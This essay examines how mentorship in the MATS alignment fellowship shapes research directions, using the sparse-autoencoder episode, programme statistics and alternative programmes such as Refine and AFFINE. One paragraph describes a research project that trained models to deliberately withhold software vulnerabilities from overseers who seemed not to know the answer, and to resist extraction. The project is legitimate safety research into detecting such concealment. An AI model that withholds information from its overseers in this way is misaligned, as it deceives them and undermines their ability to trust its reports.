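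Wentworth replied that he was objecting to which work becomes popular, since every field produces a lot of bad work. Gao answered that popularity had been a poor guide in AI as well. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale. This is a good defence of unfashionable research, but it is less reassuring about mentorship, because OpenAI could continue without those academics' approval, while a fellow with an equally unpopular idea needs a mentor to accept it.

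Two later reviewers disagreed about *The Field of AI Alignment*. One thought much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation by people with different taste, and said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Wentworth had blamed recruitment from university clubs and wanted people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% of fellows had a PhD or were studying for one. The other found the account of flinching from hard problems insightful but thought researchers with well-developed taste can also do great work by following their curiosity. Like Wentworth's dispute with Perez, this disagreement is partly about where good research starts.

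Wentworth doesn't count how many Alices leave or how many Bobs stay. His account of selection is plausible because funders and mentors can see a paper more easily than a reduction in risk. But this would be true whether the popular work was valuable or worthless, so it can't show that Bob chose badly.

Some fellows have since found a way to work on Alice's problem. In October 2026, MATS listed a project that trained models to withhold software vulnerabilities when their overseer seemed not to know the answer. The models resist attempts to extract this information, so other researchers can use them to test extraction methods. Gao could reasonably call this a first step. Wentworth might call it another of Carol's easier problems, because the researchers know what each model is withholding.

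### What MATS fellows work on

Interpretability accounted for 52% of presentations at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme. MATS thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, was over-represented, so it planned to accept fewer mentors in that area and more in evaluations, oversight and control. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* also recognises that too many mentors with one style of research could steer the whole field, since the programme had about 60 fellows and the field about 500 technical researchers.

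For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted a smaller share of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor than of the applicants in evaluations or in oversight and control. Even so, a larger share of fellows than of mentors worked on interpretability.

By summer 2026, interpretability was no longer the largest group. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* sorts 34 empirical streams by subject and omits Nanda's stream because he selects fellows separately.

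| Subject | Streams |
|---|---|
| AI control and oversight | 13 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 11 |
| Interpretability | 8 |
| Security | 2 |
| Other | 1 |

One stream counts under both interpretability and control. Interpretability therefore appears in about 24% of these streams, or 26% with Nanda's included. A share of streams isn't directly comparable with a share of presentations, but the change is in the direction MATS intended.

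MATS also widened its range of subjects in autumn 2026 by adding tracks on biosecurity and on founding organisations, but most of its technical streams still share a method. For winter 2027, it lists 37 streams under its empirical track and six under theory. Four of those six also appear under empirical, which leaves only Richard Ngo's stream and the Alignment Research Center's under theory alone. The empirical track is the largest, and MATS defines it by its use of machine learning experiments rather than by any single agenda. Two mentors in it may therefore study very different risks while both assuming that the way to make progress is to experiment on current models.

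Kidd has acknowledged that MATS's mentors and agendas have increasingly shifted from theoretical to empirical. He thinks that people strong at bringing new theoretical ideas into the field, whom MATS calls Connectors, make up a smaller share of each cohort than before, but that their number has generally grown as the programme has expanded.

If the field changed because it learned something, rather than because it narrowed, there should be evidence that came before the change and justified it. MATS decided to reduce its share of mechanistic interpretability before its summer 2024 programme, well ahead of the best-known negative results on sparse autoencoders in 2025. It was correcting for crowding, which was sensible even without evidence that the agenda had failed.

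The move from theory to experiments is harder to attribute to a particular result. Models have become much more capable, so researchers can now run experiments that were impossible in 2022. That is a good reason for some people to switch, but it doesn't show that the theoretical questions matter less. MATS could help settle this by publishing how many theorists apply to mentor each year and how advisors from different areas rate them. If few apply, the shortage starts before MATS selects anyone. If many apply and only the empirical advisors rate them poorly, shared taste becomes a more likely explanation.

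A commenter on the winter 2023–24 retrospective had the opposite worry, that MATS was too slow to follow the field's growing interest in governance. Some delay may be useful, because a programme that follows every change in opinion reinforces each new fashion.

### The bet on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, small networks meant to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, are an example of influential mentors backing the same method. One of the two papers that introduced them to language model research in 2023 had a MATS fellow, Hoagy Cunningham, as lead author and a MATS mentor, Lee Sharkey, as a co-author. A team at Anthropic developed the method in the same year.

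Interest then grew quickly. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another MATS mentor, attributes much of this growth to Nanda's charisma and the number of young researchers he was mentoring.

MATS fellows or alumni worked on at least nine papers about the method. Nanda co-wrote five of them and Sharkey three. Several were attempts to improve the autoencoders. Braun, Taylor and colleagues changed the training so that the features would affect what the model does. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained nested sets of features to stop broad concepts from splitting into fragments. Mudide, Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the compute needed to train very large autoencoders.

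A few mentors supervised most of these projects, which never dominated the programme. The summer 2024 cohort had about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, and three of the first 15 papers that MATS lists for it are about sparse autoencoders.

MATS fellows and alumni also helped test whether the method was useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues built a set of eight measures, including practical ones such as removing knowledge from a model, because most earlier work had relied on scores of unclear relevance. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used autoencoder features to classify text in four difficult conditions, such as having few examples or many wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team, which had really wanted the autoencoders to do better, recounts being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once it found a strong, simpler method for comparison.

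Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that their classifiers had not seen in training. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did almost perfectly even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't even fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

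The team wouldn't have changed course on this result alone. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results in classification, removing knowledge and steering a model's behaviour, and there were few clear successes. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if the method were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which it beat simpler methods. So they cut back their work on it, though the features had helped them notice formatting quirks in their own data that revealed the answers.

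One critic objected that the experiment tested a broader idea, that classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few understandable concepts, and so gave little evidence about autoencoders in particular. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, later provided more direct evidence, using artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Researchers could therefore have kept improving the reconstruction without finding the concepts they were looking for.

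This case supports both sides of the argument about following mentors. Nanda, who did much to popularise the method, co-wrote some of the most important evidence against it and publicly scaled back his team's work on it. A fellow in his stream would have heard about the problems early, from someone who understood them. But the demanding comparisons came after many of the improvements to the method, and a mentor with different tastes might have asked for them sooner.

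The retreat from sparse autoencoders may have spread as easily as the enthusiasm for them. Garriga-Alonso writes that people now tell him the method doesn't work, implying that he should study something else. He thinks this is an overcorrection, though the method never helped his own research, and DeepMind's announcement seems to him to have been the turning point. If he is right, one mentor's circle strongly influenced both when people took up the method and when they dropped it.

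Other fields don't always react this way. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford, compares interpretability with post-training, which adjusts a model after its initial training. Some reports attributed supposed breakthroughs in post-training to contaminated test data, but researchers kept working and made progress.

None of the eight newest projects on MATS's research page in mid-November 2026 was about sparse autoencoders. At least one fellow was still working on them earlier that year, and had Claude improve the method overnight, raising its score on an artificial benchmark from 0.88 to 0.95. Smith and colleagues had asked researchers who stayed with the method to study why it fails on useful tasks instead of improving its usual scores. It seems better for a few people to study those failures while most move on than for everybody to stay or everybody to leave.

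### Learning from a mentor without deferring

Deference means adopting a mentor's view of what matters without examining the reasons for it. According to MATS, newcomers who never learn how experts think become overconfident and repeat basic mistakes, but if they accept everything the experts think, the field gets stuck with its existing approaches. MATS therefore wants fellows to learn their mentors' models of the problem, then question the assumptions and argue about them with other fellows. It says its exercises have included identifying threat models and alternately building and breaking proposed solutions.

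A fellow who understands the case for a project might write the same paper as one who defers to a mentor, but would explain the project differently. In 2024, a fellow who understood the case for sparse autoencoders could have said that their features should make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data. They would also have known to stop if a simple probe did just as well, because that would weaken the case. A fellow who was deferring could only have said that the features were important because the mentor thought so, and would not have known which result should make them stop.

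Fellows have reasons to defer even when a programme tells them not to, since their mentor writes their reference and must endorse their extension. There is little evidence that they resist. On Turner's website, a former fellow says that his stream taught her to form and test her own opinions about alignment. That is encouraging, but a mentor's recruitment page is unlikely to feature someone who learned only to agree. MATS also encourages agreement when it scores how applicants rank AI risks, since it gives credit for matching a reference answer. It could instead score the reasons applicants give, including reasons for disagreeing.

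MATS protects against shared taste mainly through its choice of mentors. It wants a varied set of research bets, and staff can pick mentors rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range. Kidd partly credits this attention to diversity for the growing number of Connectors. But staff can choose only from the people who apply, and mentors who work on different subjects may still judge projects the same way.

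MATS could measure this by giving 30 mentors the same 20 proposals, including some unusual ones, and asking each mentor privately which they would supervise. Staff could then compare how often three randomly chosen mentors all reject a proposal with how often they would if they judged independently. This would show roughly where MATS falls between the 22% and the 60% in the invented example. Some agreement would be healthy because some proposals are plainly bad, so staff should ask mentors why they rejected the unusual proposals that nearly everybody turned down.

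### Programmes without a mentor's agenda

Refine, the incubator that Adam Shimi ran at Conjecture in 2022, tried to produce researchers with radically different agendas instead of placing them on established researchers' projects. Shimi reports in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own research, but it wasn't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, another had moved to building up the field, and the last felt they needed to learn more first.

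Shimi thought part of the problem was recruitment. He had advertised mostly to people who already followed online discussions of effective altruism and rationality, so he was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. He also wished he had begun with a thorough introduction to existing research and tried harder to find gaps in people's understanding of alignment. New ideas seem to require a good knowledge of old ones, which is also why MATS has mentors.

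A trial of five people over three months can't show that the approach fails. Another researcher thought Shimi's standard was too harsh, because even a very good programme would mostly produce variations on existing ideas. Participants published about 25 forum posts, and Shimi expected most or all of them to contribute to the field. He closed Refine after one cohort, partly because MATS was growing and partly because he thought his own research was more neglected. A participant in the first MATS pilot remembered it as more open-ended than the apprenticeships that followed, so by then there was less room for this kind of exploration elsewhere too.

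In 2026, a month-long seminar called AFFINE tried peer tutoring with 30 participants, who used an app to list the topics they could explain and learned mostly from one another. Its organisers argue that there aren't enough good mentors and that working under one discourages the independence they want. They also think short programmes push people to accept an existing way of framing alignment, because nothing else produces results quickly enough.

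The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers then told them plainly to do ambitious theoretical work and not to expect much progress in a month. This finally removed the pressure to publish, but everyone also learned from it what sort of research to value.

AFFINE also had mentors, 19 according to its credits, including Richard Ngo and Vanessa Kosoy, who have both mentored at MATS. Participants could hear from many mentors instead of depending on one, so they should be less likely to defer to any individual. But people who come together because they think the field neglects philosophical foundations can share a taste as strongly as those in an empirical stream do.

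A month later, participants rated AFFINE's effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10 and their willingness to recommend it at 9.1. The organisers warn against taking such numbers seriously and admit they can't measure their main aim, which was to free people to think. They plan another seminar with more unscheduled time and want to give each participant a mentor as a point of contact. They could test participants' independence by asking outsiders to read their later proposals and guess which mentors had taught them. If the outsiders guessed correctly most of the time, peer tutoring would have changed how people learned without making their ideas much more varied.

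### Evidence from academic careers

Academic research has a much longer record of mentorship than alignment does. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. The researchers grouped each pair's papers into topics by which ones other researchers cited together. They counted a topic as one of the mentor's main topics if the mentor had published more on it than on their median topic.

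In all three fields, less of mentees' citation impact came from work on their mentors' main topics than from work on their mentors' secondary topics or on new ones. Mentees who eventually surpassed their mentors tended to start early on the secondary topics and then branch out.

Mentees had the most long-term impact when their work was moderately different from their mentor's, and less when it was very similar or very different. Those who kept writing many papers with their mentor tended to have less impact, at least in chemistry and neuroscience. Mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact.

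The first result is weaker evidence than it seems for learning from a mentor and then doing something a little different. Mentees worked on fewer of their mentors' main topics than secondary ones, so the smaller share of impact may partly reflect how they spent their time. The study also covers only scientists with at least 20 papers, and its main comparisons use careers of more than 30 years. This leaves out people who became independent too early and left science, which could make independence look safer than it was.

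It is also unclear how much of this applies to alignment. Xing and colleagues measured citations, and a mentee may get few citations for work on a mentor's main topic because the mentor is already famous for it. A project that lowers a risk is just as useful when the mentor gets the credit. In a new field, the mentor's main topic may also be the most important problem anyone knows how to work on. The study follows people for decades, while a MATS fellow has ten to twelve weeks.

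A fellow with so little time usually does best to stay close to the mentor's main work, where the mentor can spot mistakes quickly. The extension adds six to twelve months, enough to try one of the mentor's side interests or a question the mentor considers less promising but can still criticise well.
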